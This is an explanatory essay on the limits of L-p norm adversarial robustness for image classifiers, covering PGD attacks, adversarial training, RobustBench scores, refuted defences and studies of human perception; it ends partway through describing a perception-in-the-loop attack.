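# Limits of L-p Norm Adversarial Robustness as a Research Target

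## How the norm-ball game works and how it is scored

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually very slightly, so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong answer to it. In the best-known cases, the input is a photograph. For example, a neural network correctly labels a picture of a horse, but answers "deer" after an attacker shifts the colour values of the pixels by amounts that most viewers would miss. Researchers call a model adversarially robust when it keeps its correct answers under such changes. Most of them measure the size of a change with an L-p norm, one of a family of mathematical distances, and consider only changes below a fixed size. Robustness in this narrow sense has been a research target in its own right for most of a decade, with its own benchmark and records. Its critics include security researchers who doubt that real attackers work this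 way.

The subject in its present form dates from 2013, when Christian Szegedy and colleagues, in *Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks*, used numerical optimisation to search for the smallest change to a picture that would make an image classifier mislabel it. The classifiers did well on ordinary photographs, but the search kept finding such changes, and they were hard to see. Networks with a different design, or trained on different photographs, also misclassified many of the altered pictures, so the fault did not seem specific to one network. A year later, Ian Goodfellow and colleagues showed that one quick calculation per picture was often enough. In 2017 Aleksander Madry and colleagues expressed attack and defence as a single optimisation problem, which the field still uses.

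RobustBench, the field's public leaderboard, includes one ordinary, undefended network for comparison. It correctly classifies 94.78% of unaltered test pictures and 0.0% of attacked ones.

### Distances and balls

To a computer, a picture is a list of numbers. CIFAR-10, the dataset behind much of this research, consists of small colour photographs in ten classes, such as frog, ship and truck. Each photograph is 32 by 32 pixels, and each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, for a total of 3,072 values. Image files store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, which researchers usually divide by 255 to get a number from 0 to 1. An attacker changes the picture x by adding another list of 3,072 numbers, written δ.

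A norm condenses that list into one number, its size. Four versions matter here:

- L0 counts the entries of δ that differ from zero, whatever their size.
- L1 adds up the absolute sizes of all the entries.
- L2 squares the entries, adds up the squares and takes the square root. This is ordinary straight-line length.
- L-infinity takes the largest absolute entry and ignores the rest.

The general formula for p of 1 or more is ‖δ‖ₚ = (|δ₁|ᵖ + |δ₂|ᵖ + …)^(1/p), and L-infinity is its limit as p grows. L0 is not strictly a norm, since doubling every entry doesn't change the number of nonzero entries, but researchers treat it as one of the family. If an attacker changes four values by 0.03, −0.04, 0 and 0, the change has an L0 size of 2, an L1 size of 0.07, an L2 size of 0.05 and an L-infinity size of 0.04.

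A norm ball is the set of all inputs within a fixed distance, the radius ε, of a starting input. In three dimensions, the L2 ball is a round ball and the L-infinity ball is a cube. The usual radii on CIFAR-10 are 0.5 for L2 and 8/255 for L-infinity, which lets every colour value change by up to 8 on its scale of 0 to 255.

Neither of these balls contains the other, so neither is a stricter version of the other. An attacker who moves all 3,072 values by the full 8/255 stays within the L-infinity limit but produces a change of L2 length √3072 × 8/255, or about 1.74, which is more than three times the L2 radius of 0.5. Under the L2 limit, an attacker who changes only one value can move it by 0.5, which is half of the range from black to full colour and about 16 times what the L-infinity limit permits. An attacker who had to respect both limits could move only about 254 of the 3,072 values by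 the full 8/255.

A model that withstands every change in the L-infinity cube may still fail somewhere in the round L2 ball, and vice versa. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, similarly note that a model may hold up against small shifts spread over the whole picture, which L2 and L-infinity capture, but be much weaker against large shifts in a few places, which L0 and L1 capture.

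### The attack

A threat model states what an attacker wants, knows and can change. In the standard version of the game, the attacker wants the model to output a wrong class, no matter which. The attacker has white-box access, which means access to the complete model, including its weights, the learned numbers that determine its output. The attacker can replace the original picture with any input in the norm ball around it. This ball is the perturbation set, the collection of altered inputs that the threat model allows.

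To search that set the attacker needs a measure of progress, and the usual one is the loss, the same quantity that developers minimise when they train a model. The loss is low when the model puts high confidence in the correct label y, and it rises as that confidence falls. With f for the model, the attacker's problem is

maximise loss( f(x + δ), y ) over all δ with ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε.

For a large network no formula gives the answer. Attackers approximate it, most often with projected gradient descent, or PGD. (The attacker is in fact climbing. "Descent" refers to the negative of the loss.) A run in the L-infinity ball goes like this:

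1. The attacker starts from a random δ inside the ball.
2. A backward pass through the network yields the gradient, which gives for each of the 3,072 values the rate at which the loss would change if that value rose a little.
3. The attacker keeps only the sign of each entry of the gradient and moves every value by the same small step α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Any value that has left the ball goes back to the nearest permitted value. This is the projection.
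5. The attacker repeats steps 2 to 4 a set number of times.

As a formula, one round is δ_new = project( δ_old + α × sign(gradient) ).

For example, with a radius of 8, a colour value of 100 on the scale of 0 to 255 may end up anywhere from 92 to 108. If the random start puts it at 103, the step is 2, and the gradient for this value is positive, the next two rounds take it to 105 and 107. The third would take it to 109, which is outside the ball, so the projection sets it to 108. By now the other 3,071 values have moved as well, and the gradient for this one may have turned negative, in which case the fourth round brings it down to 106. Ten rounds can move a value by up to 20, and the permitted range is only 16 wide, so a value that starts at one edge can still reach the other.

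Dropping the size of the gradient suits the cube because each value has its own limit, independent of the others, so even a value with a small gradient may as well move the full step. In the L2 ball, all the values share one limit. The attacker therefore follows the gradient itself, scaled to a fixed length, and the projection shrinks the whole of δ whenever it is longer than ε.

### The defence

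Madry and colleagues' formulation puts the attacker's problem inside the developer's. With θ for the weights of the model, the developer tries to

minimise over θ the average, over pictures x with labels y, of [ the maximum over ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε of loss( f_θ(x + δ), y ) ].

The inner part of this min-max problem is to find the worst allowed change to each picture, and the outer part is to find weights that keep the loss low even on the changed pictures. Adversarial training is the practical method for doing this. For each batch of training pictures, the developer runs an attack against the current weights and updates the weights on the attacked pictures. The developer then runs a new attack for the next batch, because the earlier one was computed against weights that have since changed.

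Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) show what the recipe involves at full scale in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They attacked each training picture with ten PGD steps of 2/255 inside the ball of 8/255, and they used a variant of the loss that balances performance on attacked and ordinary pictures. A ten-step attack makes a round of training take about nine times as much computation as a normal one. Their best model also learned from 300 million pictures generated by other neural networks. Training it for a dataset that the same group calls a "toy" took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations.

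### Robust accuracy, and why attacks overstate it

Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test pictures that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy, as Scionis and colleagues define it, is the share that the model still classifies correctly under every change of size at most ε. Nobody can check all of these changes, because the L-infinity ball of 8/255 around one CIFAR-10 picture allows up to 17 settings for each of 3,072 values, or roughly 10³⁷⁸⁰ different image files.

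Researchers can test a model's robustness by attacking it. A successful attack shows that the model is not robust on that picture, because it produces an altered version that the model gets wrong. If the attack fails, the picture may be safe, or the attacker may have searched badly. The share of pictures that the model still classifies correctly under attack is therefore an upper bound on its true robust accuracy, and a better attack can only lower that bound. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues show this in *RobustBench*, the documentation of the leaderboard's software, with 50 pictures and one fixed model. The model classifies 46 of the pictures correctly before any attack. A simple PGD attack leaves 29 (58%), a stronger version of PGD leaves 27, and a further variant leaves 26 (52%).

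The difference here is three pictures out of 50, but in published work it has sometimes accounted for nearly all of the reported robustness. Some defences leave the gradient flat or misleading without removing the adversarial examples, so PGD fails to find them and the model looks robust. The RobustBench table for CIFAR-10 includes four defences from 2019 and 2020, two of them from major conferences, whose robust accuracy under a standard set of attacks is between 0.00% and 1.35%.

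That battery is AutoAttack, which Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein published in 2020. It runs four attacks in sequence and needs no tuning. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, and a third looks for the nearest point at which the model's answer changes. The fourth, Square Attack, works by random trial and uses no gradients, which makes it useful against models with misleading gradients. A picture counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. According to the *RobustBench* paper, a large study found that AutoAttack gave a tighter estimate of robustness than the original publication for almost every defence.

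RobustBench built a leaderboard on this attack, with fixed test sets and radii, because there were more than 3,000 papers on the subject and it was often unclear which methods worked. To keep the scores comparable, Croce and colleagues generally accept only models that have non-zero gradients with respect to their input, give the same output each time for the same input, and run no optimisation loop when they classify. They think defences that break these conditions often make gradient attacks harder to run without making the model much more robust. They also invite outside researchers to submit adaptive attacks, each designed against one particular defence, and rank models by the lowest figure that anyone has obtained.

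AutoAttack is a good common yardstick, but its figure is only an upper bound on a model's robust accuracy. One model from 2021 scores 71.28% under AutoAttack, but falls to 64.20% when the attacker adds altered pictures made against a related model. Another drops from 18.50% to 7.40% after more runs of attacks from the standard battery. Scionis and colleagues assembled their own sets of attacks and, at their largest computing budget, matched or beat AutoAttack on 10 of 13 defences in the L-infinity ball and on all 13 in the L1 ball.

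Certified robustness means a proof that no input inside a stated norm ball changes the model's answer. One way to get such a proof is to pass ranges through the network instead of single numbers. A colour value of 100, for example, becomes the range from 92 to 108. Each layer turns ranges into new ranges, and the last layer gives a lowest possible score for the correct class and a highest possible score for each of the others. If the correct class's lowest score is above the highest score of every other class, no attack inside the ball can change the answer, including attacks not yet invented. The ranges are usually wider than what real inputs can produce, so a proof can fail even when no adversarial example exists. The certified share of pictures is therefore a lower bound on the share that is truly robust.

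One entry on RobustBench has both bounds. Its developers could prove 32.24% of the test pictures safe, and the model still classified 32.64% correctly under AutoAttack, so the true figure lies within a range of 0.4 percentage points. The tradeoff for this precision is low accuracy, since the model classifies only 44.73% of ordinary pictures correctly. A certificate also guarantees nothing outside its ball. Zhao (2026) similarly remarks in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory, that a robustness guarantee may depend on a threat model that natural shifts in the data do not imply.

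### Where the scores stand

Under today's standard attack, Madry and colleagues' original model has 44.04% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 within an L-infinity ball of radius 8/255. The best models from later years score 59.53% (2019), 65.87% (2020), 71.07% (2023) and 73.71% (2024). More than half of the gain had come by the end of 2019. Bartoldson and colleagues, whose model scores 73.71%, predict that robust accuracy would level off near 90% with further scaling.

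That 2024 record still led the board on 2 April 2026. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), a July 2026 survey of 186 RobustBench models, found none newer than 2024. Some lists put a different model first, with 75.28%. This is the record model plus MeanSparse, an add-on that damps small variations in the network's internal signals. Its 75.28% is the score under AutoAttack alone, and a further attack lowered it to 73.10%, which puts the model second.

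| Dataset and ball | Leading model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Basis of the robust score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% | Lowest known |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | Wang and colleagues, 2023 | 95.54% | 84.97% | Lowest known |
| ImageNet, L-infinity 4/255 | MeanSparse, 2024 | 78.80% | 62.12% | AutoAttack only |

ImageNet is a far larger dataset, with full-sized photographs in 1,000 classes. The 62.12% comes from Bunzel, who ranks by AutoAttack, and the experience with MeanSparse on CIFAR-10 is a reason to expect that an adaptive attack would lower it. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale (2024)* makes a stronger claim outside the leaderboard, reporting a gain of 11.4 points over the earlier ImageNet record under AutoAttack. ImageNet scores are not directly comparable with CIFAR-10 scores. The ImageNet radius of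 4/255 is half the CIFAR-10 radius, but a picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so the corners of the cube around it lie at an L2 distance of about 6.1, against 1.74 on CIFAR-10.

Robust models are less accurate on clean inputs, and papers seldom make this loss easy to see. The best undefended classifiers reach 99.50% on CIFAR-10 and 91.00% on ImageNet, so the leading robust ImageNet model is about 12 points behind in clean accuracy. Part of that gap reflects different network designs. When Bunzel compared robust models with undefended ones of the same or a similar design, the average loss was 7.6 points for the CIFAR-10 L-infinity ball and 8.5 on ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 figure is less precise because many of those designs have no published undefended score, so he had to use the score of a related design.

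A leaderboard score also describes a model at only one radius. As ε grows from zero, a model's robust accuracy falls from its clean accuracy towards zero, and the curves of two models can cross. Scionis and colleagues found that this happens often. When they moved ε away from the customary value, 17 CIFAR-10 defences shifted by at least five places in the L2 ranking, and all ten of their ImageNet models shifted by at least two in the L-infinity ranking. They propose ranking each defence by the area between its curve and the best curve any of the defences achieves. This removes the need to pick a radius, but researchers still have to pick a norm.

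## Why researchers use the norm ball, and what a result in it proves

The norm ball lets researchers mark a model's answers automatically, even though a fixed norm and radius look arbitrary as an imitation of an attacker. Ian Goodfellow gave this reason for using it in *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018), the written version of a talk to security researchers. Attackers can submit any input, so a thorough test would cover inputs far from any dataset. But a test needs correct answers, and nobody has labelled most possible inputs. Paying people to label every attacked picture is slow and expensive. If a photograph shows a frog and the ball around it is small enough, every picture in the ball also shows a frog, so a computer can mark the model's answers without asking anyone.

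On this account, researchers should make the radius ε as large as they can without changing the right answer, because a larger ball lets them test more of the input space. Goodfellow calls it a common misconception that the radius is meant to keep the change invisible to humans.

Goodfellow prefers L-infinity to L2 for the same reason. His example is MNIST, a dataset of small grey images of handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 to 1. If the 1s are left out, because many look like 7s, the closest two digits of different classes in L2 are a 4 and a 9, which are 2.83 apart. Random noise of up to 0.3 per pixel leaves a 4 easy to read but moves it an L2 distance of 4.8. An L2 ball around a 4 that is large enough to contain the noisy version can therefore also contain a 9. In L-infinity, the noise has size 0.3, while the closest two digits of different classes are 0.76 apart. He adds that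 the best distance depends on the task, and that L0 and L1 do better in other examples.

He calls the norm-ball problem a "toy game" and "the drosophila of adversarial machine learning", after the fruit fly that geneticists study because it is easy to breed. He does not present it as a model of real security, but he thinks it suits basic research because it is clear and difficult. The CIFAR-10 scores suggest that it is still difficult.

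### Refuted defences

A claim about robustness within a norm ball is precise enough to be proven wrong. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) give 90% accuracy under L-infinity changes of at most 0.031 (about 8/255), against an attacker with full access to the model, as an example of a complete claim. A critic can refute it by producing enough altered images within that limit to bring accuracy below 90%, and anyone can check the refutation by measuring the distances and running the model.

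"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven relied on gradients that were missing, random or unusable. The paper's new attacks broke six of these seven completely and one partly, within the threat model that each defence's paper had chosen.

Thermometer encoding, one of the broken defences, shows how this works. It converts each colour value into a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes six ones followed by four zeros. A tiny change in colour usually leaves the row unchanged, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and ordinary PGD cannot use it to find an attack. Its developers combined the encoding with adversarial training and reported 80% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. Athalye and colleagues ran pictures through the real encoding but calculated the gradient from a smooth approximation of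 it. Accuracy fell to 30%, well below what they measured for adversarial training without the encoding. The two defences that kept their claimed scores were Madry and colleagues' adversarial training and a close relative of it.

The critique *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) counted 18 refuted defences. Researchers responded by testing their defences against adaptive attacks, and nearly all new papers did so by 2020, but this didn't help much. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) examined thirteen defences from leading conferences and got around all of them with known techniques. The developers of twelve accepted the result, and the remaining group did not reply. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) counts more than thirty peer-reviewed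 defences that later work showed to be ineffective.

Researchers who attack a defence must also keep to the norm limit. In 2024 Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan proposed a defence that combines a network's answers at several noisy resolutions. A team of attackers soon reported that they had cut its robust accuracy to nearly zero. Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, reports that their code ran the attack in up to 20 rounds and measured the limit of 8/255 from the previous round's output instead of from the original picture. The total change reached about 15.8/255 after two rounds and 23.6/255 after three, and could reach 160/255 after 20.

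Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) admitted the mistake and reran the test. In the corrected version of their report, *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, the attack still cut robust accuracy from 62% to 11% on CIFAR-10 and from 48% to 14% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. Fort's preliminary figure for a larger version of the model on CIFAR-100 is above 20%. The two sides still disagree about how robust the defence is, but they settled the dispute about the attack quickly because the perturbation limit was numerical.

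Zhang and colleagues needed only known techniques to break the defence. They lowered its CIFAR-10 accuracy to 32.6% by attacking a simplified copy of the model without the voting rule that hid the gradients. They lowered it further by averaging out the defence's randomness, running the attack for more steps and changing the loss.

Researchers disagree about whether this record counts for or against the game. Gilmer and colleagues find it "disquieting" that a field relies on a single measure when later work so often overturns its reported values. They don't expect a full remedy, because calculating the exact robust accuracy is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in general. A defender of the game can answer that a good test is supposed to expose false claims. Both points seem right, but the second needs qualifying because many of the false claims had already passed peer review.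 Refuting a claim also requires working code. Carlini and colleagues selected 211 varied defence papers with public code and could get the code running for only 46. They don't suggest that the rest are wrong, since most of the failures came from outdated software or missing instructions.

### Hardness inversion

If one attacker can do everything that another can, and more, a model's robust accuracy against the stronger attacker cannot be higher. When a paper reports that it is, Gilmer and colleagues call this a hardness inversion, and it means that somebody ran the stronger attack badly. The principle yields several quick checks:

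- Robust accuracy must not rise when the radius grows.
- With an unlimited radius it must fall to zero, because the attacker can replace the picture with one of a different class.
- An attacker with full access to the model must do at least as well as one without it.
- An attacker who accepts any wrong answer must do at least as well as one who needs a particular wrong answer.
- An attack of many steps should do at least as well as an attack of one step.

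Thermometer encoding failed one of these checks in its developers' own tests, with 80% accuracy against an attacker with full access but only 67% against pictures altered using a different model. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), a study of attacks on classifiers for paper ballots, contains another case. At a radius of 255/255 an attacker can turn any picture into any other, but one standard attack still left a network with 16% accuracy. The researchers concluded that the attack failed because the network's gradients were misleading, and they concentrated on improving a different attack.

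Passing the checks proves little, because scores can be consistent with each other and still all be too high. The checks also work only when one attacker's options include all of another's. This is true of balls of the same norm, since the ball of radius 4/255 lies inside the ball of radius 8/255, but it often isn't true of real attackers. For example, someone who sticks tape on a road sign and someone who re-films a television broadcast each have options the other lacks.

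### From the ball to a real attacker

People who defend the norm-ball game often argue that a model which fails even this easy test cannot pass a real one. Whether that follows depends on how B, the norm ball around an input, overlaps with A, the set of everything a real attacker could submit in place of that input. A model is robust on a set if it answers correctly for every member.

| How the sets lie | The model fails somewhere in B | The model is right everywhere in B |
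|---|---|---|
| B lies inside A | It also fails in A, because the attacker can submit the same input | It may still fail in the rest of A |
| A lies inside B | It may still be robust on A, because the failing input may lie outside A | It is robust on A |
| A and B partly overlap | It fails in A if a failing input lies in the overlap; otherwise nothing follows | It is robust on the overlap and may fail in the rest of A |

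A failure inside the norm ball proves a real weakness when an attacker can make every change the ball contains. One of Gilmer and colleagues' examples comes close to meeting this condition. A pirate streaming a boxing match wants to evade a copyright filter, and viewers will tolerate cropping, borders and worse. The pirate can also make tiny pixel changes, so a filter that fails against them has a real weakness. With malware, a small change to the numbers that describe a program may not correspond to any working program, so a failure inside the ball may be one that no attacker can use.

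Robustness inside the norm ball fully protects a system only if every input a real attacker could use lies inside that ball. For images, the attacker would have to stay very close to a given picture. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service whose attackers had to make the altered input indistinguishable from the original, and found no compelling example.

The same reasoning works for percentages, but it matters how researchers obtained them. If B lies inside A for every test picture, accuracy against the real attacker can be no higher than robust accuracy in B, so the record CIFAR-10 model would get at most 73.71% right. If A lies inside B, accuracy against the real attacker can be no lower than the true robust accuracy in B. But 73.71% is only an upper bound on that true accuracy, so it doesn't guarantee any minimum against the real attacker. A certificate does guarantee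 a minimum, so the certified model with 32.24% of pictures proved safe would get at least that share right against any attacker confined to the ball it was certified for.

The argument from failure also assumes that the real attacker knows as much as the attacker in the game and gains from any mistake. An outsider without the model's weights may never find the failing input, and a website may ban the attacker's account after one attempt. Goodfellow gives the example of someone trying to fool a face scanner at a secure building. A wrong identification helps this person only if it matches them to someone who has access.

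Many real attackers also have the advantage of choosing their starting picture, which the game draws at random from the test set. The simplest attack is to submit ordinary pictures until the model gets one wrong, which Gilmer and colleagues call the test set attack. It works on every model that makes mistakes on ordinary pictures, and adversarial training usually increases the number of those mistakes. Training can therefore make a model more robust in B but more vulnerable to this attack.

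Goodfellow disagrees with his co-authors on how to weigh this loss. He thinks the number of errors matters less than how easily attackers can find and repeat them, and he would choose a model by estimating how often it will face attack. To apply his method to current CIFAR-10 scores, suppose the best undefended classifier gets 99.50% of ordinary pictures right and no attacked ones, while the record robust model gets 93.68% of ordinary pictures and 73.71% of attacked ones right. The robust model then makes fewer errors overall once attacks exceed about 7.3% of inputs. This holds only if attackers stay inside the ball and no better attack lowers the 73.71%.

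Gilmer and colleagues also tested whether a model that succeeds in B withstands attacks outside it. They used Madry and colleagues' MNIST model, which nobody had then broken within its L-infinity ball of radius 0.3. One attack could change any pixel except the digit's pen strokes and the pixels next to them. The digits stayed readable, but the model's accuracy fell to 0%. A cruder attack, which needed no knowledge of the model, drew a straight line across the image at a random angle. The median number of tries before an error was six. A larger radius would not have fixed this, because the altered images were so far from the originals that balls large enough to include them would also contain images of other digits.

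The argument from failure is therefore a reason to worry about a model that does badly in the norm ball, at least where attackers know the model well and can make small digital changes. But it gives no reason to expect that training the model to do well in the ball will make it secure.

### Uses outside security

One reason to study the norm ball that does not depend on attackers is that it makes proofs possible. A proof needs a set with a mathematical definition. The norm ball has one, but no formula picks out all the pictures that still show a cat. The available proofs are modest, though. Randomised smoothing, a common method, classifies many noisy copies of an input and uses the majority answer to derive a guarantee that holds with high probability. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), the radii it certifies are typically smaller than changes people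 can't see.

Norm-ball methods have also helped with learning tasks other than robustness. Goodfellow points to virtual adversarial training, which trains a model to keep its output stable under small changes to unlabelled images. It ranked first in a 2018 benchmark of methods for learning from mostly unlabelled data.

Adversarial training also changes what a network learns from images. Logan Engstrom and colleagues reported in 2019 that adversarially trained networks have internal features that are easier for people to interpret than those of ordinary networks. If one adjusts random noise until an adversarially trained network represents it the same way as a photograph, the result looks like the photograph. This generally doesn't happen with an ordinary network. In 2020, Hadi Salman and colleagues studied transfer learning, in which developers train a network on one dataset and reuse it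 on another. Their adversarially trained ImageNet models were less accurate on ImageNet than ordinary ones but often did better on the new task.

Readable features do not prove robustness, however. The multi-resolution defence that Zhang and colleagues broke also had them. An attack on it that started from a blank image and aimed for "cat" produced cat-like features. That model had not been adversarially trained, so adversarial training does not seem to be the only way to get such features.

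Adversarially robust networks may also be less private. In a model inversion attack, an attacker with access to a network tries to reconstruct the pictures it was trained on. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) links the success of these attacks to adversarial robustness in high-resolution image classifiers. The proposed explanation is that robust networks represent pictures along directions that are meaningful to people, which gives an attacker something meaningful to reconstruct. Many apparent exceptions to the tradeoff among earlier defences weakened when the researchers adapted their attack to each defence.

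### The charge of convenience

*Why study perturbative adversarial attacks?*, a forum post about Gilmer and colleagues' paper, suggests that the game is popular because researchers find these attacks fun and easy to study. One short equation defines the attacks, and studying them requires no knowledge of a particular application. The post adds that the results are funny, and that they flatter human readers by showing a machine make a silly mistake.

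Borji (2022), in *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?*, instead attributes the appeal to how wrong it feels when a model makes an obvious error although the scene has hardly changed. He grants that the research has produced valuable insights, but calls the bounded game "somewhat contrived" and thinks it serves short-term goals. In his view, it has kept researchers repairing existing kinds of network when they may need a kind that relies more on shape and less on texture. He would call an altered input adversarial if it keeps its true class and fools the model, however large the change. This definition is closer to what people want from a robust model, but it requires someone to decide whether each altered picture still shows its true class, which is the problem the norm ball was meant to avoid.

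The norm ball's convenience alone is a weak reason to object to it. Goodfellow chose the norm-ball game because it was convenient, as geneticists chose the fruit fly, and some researchers now want similarly simple, measurable objectives for language models. The objection is stronger against papers that present a better score as better security. Gilmer and colleagues found well over fifty papers that used the game's standard rules, but knew of no applied work that had used them to secure a real system.

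Findings in a model organism are also supposed to carry over to other cases. Goodfellow had hoped that a simple idea would work in the norm ball and equally well on inputs that are harder to score. By 2018 he called the outcome disappointing, because the best methods trained directly on the score and their robustness did not extend beyond the ball. He recommended looking for indirect methods. Six years later, Zhang and colleagues wrote that every defence without a proof had eventually been broken, except those based on adversarial training, which is a direct method. In 2026, *Laundering AI Authority* still listed failure to transfer from one threat model to another among the limits of adversarial training.

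## Pixel distance and what people see

Many papers treat the radius as the limit of what people can see, though Goodfellow did not intend it that way. They keep the distance small so that a person looking at the picture will suspect nothing. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (Sen, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) surveyed 32 papers and found that 27 used pixel norms in their attacks. About a fifth of the 27 assumed without evidence that the norms match human perception, half followed earlier papers, and the rest gave no justification.

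Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018) argue in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples* that a small pixel distance is neither necessary nor sufficient for people to miss a change to an image. A defence built for changes within a fixed Lp distance may not stop the much larger changes that people also miss. Some changes within that distance are obvious to people, and a model trained on them may learn to give answers that people would not.

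### An edge moved by one pixel

If a 32 by 32 colour picture is black on its left half and white on its right, moving the boundary one pixel to the right turns a column of 32 pixels from white to black. Each pixel has three colour values, so 96 values change by 1, the full range. The L2 size of this change is √96, or about 9.8, roughly 20 times the usual radius of 0.5. Its L-infinity size is 1, the largest possible and about 32 times the usual radius of 8/255. Few people would notice the difference without seeing both pictures together.

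Painting a white rectangle of 4 by 8 pixels in the middle of the black half, with the boundary left where it was, also changes 96 values by 1. Every norm in the family therefore gives this change exactly the same size as the moved boundary, although anyone would see the rectangle.

A change of 8/255 in all 3,072 values, which would look like a faint tint or grain, also has nearly the same L1 size, about 96. *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) compares attacks on ImageNet photographs at matched L1 sizes, with and without a cap on the change to any single value. The capped versions were closer to the originals on learned perceptual distances, which use neural networks to approximate human judgement. The paper did not test people.

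Slightly shifting or rotating an image can produce large pixel distances in ordinary photographs too, though a sharp black-and-white edge is an extreme case. Engstrom and colleagues slightly rotated or shifted two CIFAR-10 photographs, which made a network classify a dog as a cat and a horse as a truck. Sharif and colleagues measured how far the altered photographs were from the originals. They looked much alike, but at least 3,010 of the 3,072 values in each had changed, the L2 distances were at least 15.83, and the L-infinity distances were at least 0.87.

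### Small distances that change what people see

To test the other direction, Sharif and colleagues recruited 399 people in the United States for three online studies, one each for L0, L2 and L-infinity. Each participant labelled 25 pictures, choosing from ten classes. In each study, one group saw ordinary test pictures, a second saw pictures altered to fool one of Madry and colleagues' networks, and a third saw pictures altered by about the same distance to fool both the network and people. For L0, a team member made the third group's pictures by hand in a photo editor. For L2 and L-infinity, an algorithm steered the attack towards pictures with low structural similarity (SSIM) to the original. SSIM compares brightness, contrast and local structure.

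| Norm and dataset | Size of the change | Participants | Correct on unaltered pictures | Correct when altered to fool the network | Correct when altered to fool both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0, MNIST | 4.5–4.9% of pixels on average | 201 | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| L2, CIFAR-10 | 6 | 99 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| L-infinity, CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 99 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

Pictures at the same distance from their originals were easy to label in one group and hard in another. Participants in the L0 study were confident in their wrong answers.

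These distances are larger than the usual limits, however. An L2 distance of 6 is 12 times the usual radius, and the researchers chose it because they found no published limit. An L-infinity distance of 0.1 is about three times the usual 8/255. The studies therefore don't show that people mislabel pictures within the usual limits. Sharif and colleagues also don't claim that the changes to pictures in earlier papers were visible, only that the norm limit alone did not ensure they were invisible. Labelling is also a coarse test, since a person may notice that a picture has been altered and still recognise what it shows.

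### The point at which people notice

Sen and colleagues directly measured how strong a change to a picture must be before people notice it. Participants saw a photograph of a panda, a macaw or a cat, pressed a key to strengthen one change step by step, and stopped when the picture first looked different from the original. The researchers used ten patterns of change for each photograph, two from standard attacks and eight of their own design. In the designed patterns, each step moved the affected pixel values by 1 on a 0 to 255 scale. The researchers enrolled 68 online workers and kept the 42 who passed four attention checks.

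The designed patterns make it possible to test every pixel norm at once. If a pattern moves s values by a steps each, its size is

‖δ‖ₚ = a × s^(1/p).

People did not notice changes at a fixed norm threshold, for any p. If they had, two patterns that affect the same number of values in the same photograph would have become visible at the same step. On the cat, scattered changes to 288 red values became visible at a median of 62 steps, but changes to 288 red values around the eyes became visible at a median of 37. On the panda, the median was 57.5 steps for 288 scattered red values and 31 for all three colours of 96 scattered pixels, which is also 288 values.

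Another panda result fits pixel norms even less well, because changes were harder to see when they covered more of the picture. Participants noticed changes to a central square of 101 by 101 pixels at a median of 6 steps, but needed 9.5 steps when the same kind of change covered the whole picture, including that square. No pixel norm gets smaller when more values change, so none can account for this difference. The researchers suspect that the square's outline stood out against the black-and-white animal.

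Sen and colleagues also compared how much different measures varied across all the pictures in which people first noticed a change. The pixel 3-norm varied less than the other pixel norms, SSIM, a distance between colour histograms and a distance between a neural network's internal signals, but it still varied a lot. The study used only three photographs, and participants could go back to the original at any time, which a real inspector often can't do.

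L2 looks better in a study by Fezza, Bakhti and colleagues (2019), *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification*. They attacked 12 ImageNet photographs with six methods at five strengths, and 18 people rated the 360 results alongside the originals, from 1 (very annoying) to 5 (imperceptible). They then compared these ratings with L0, L2, L-infinity and fifteen measures of image quality, using rank correlation, which is 1 when a measure ranks the images as people do. L-infinity scored 0.645, the lowest of the eighteen. L0 scored 0.915 and L2 scored 0.958. Only one specialised measure beat L2, with 0.973. The peak signal-to-noise ratio tied with L2 because it is calculated from the L2 distance.

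Fezza and colleagues conclude that the norms are unsuitable for measuring visible change. Their data support this for L-infinity, the norm behind most of the leaderboard's headline scores, but much less for L2. Their result probably differs from Sen and colleagues' because the two studies used different kinds of pictures. All six attacks in Fezza and colleagues' study followed the network's gradient, and their strengths ranged from invisible to severe, so a measure could do well just by telling strong attacks from weak ones. Sen and colleagues compared very different patterns. Their comparison matters more for judging a norm ball, because the ball allows every pattern within its size limit.

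### Attacks guided by human judgement

An attacker can also do without a distance. Salamati, Soudjani and Majumdar (2019), in *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples*, built an attack that works as follows:

1. A program generates a set of altered pictures.
2. It hides the ones that the model still classifies correctly.
3. A person picks the remaining pictures that look closest to the original.
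4. The program generates new candidates around those picks, and the process repeats.

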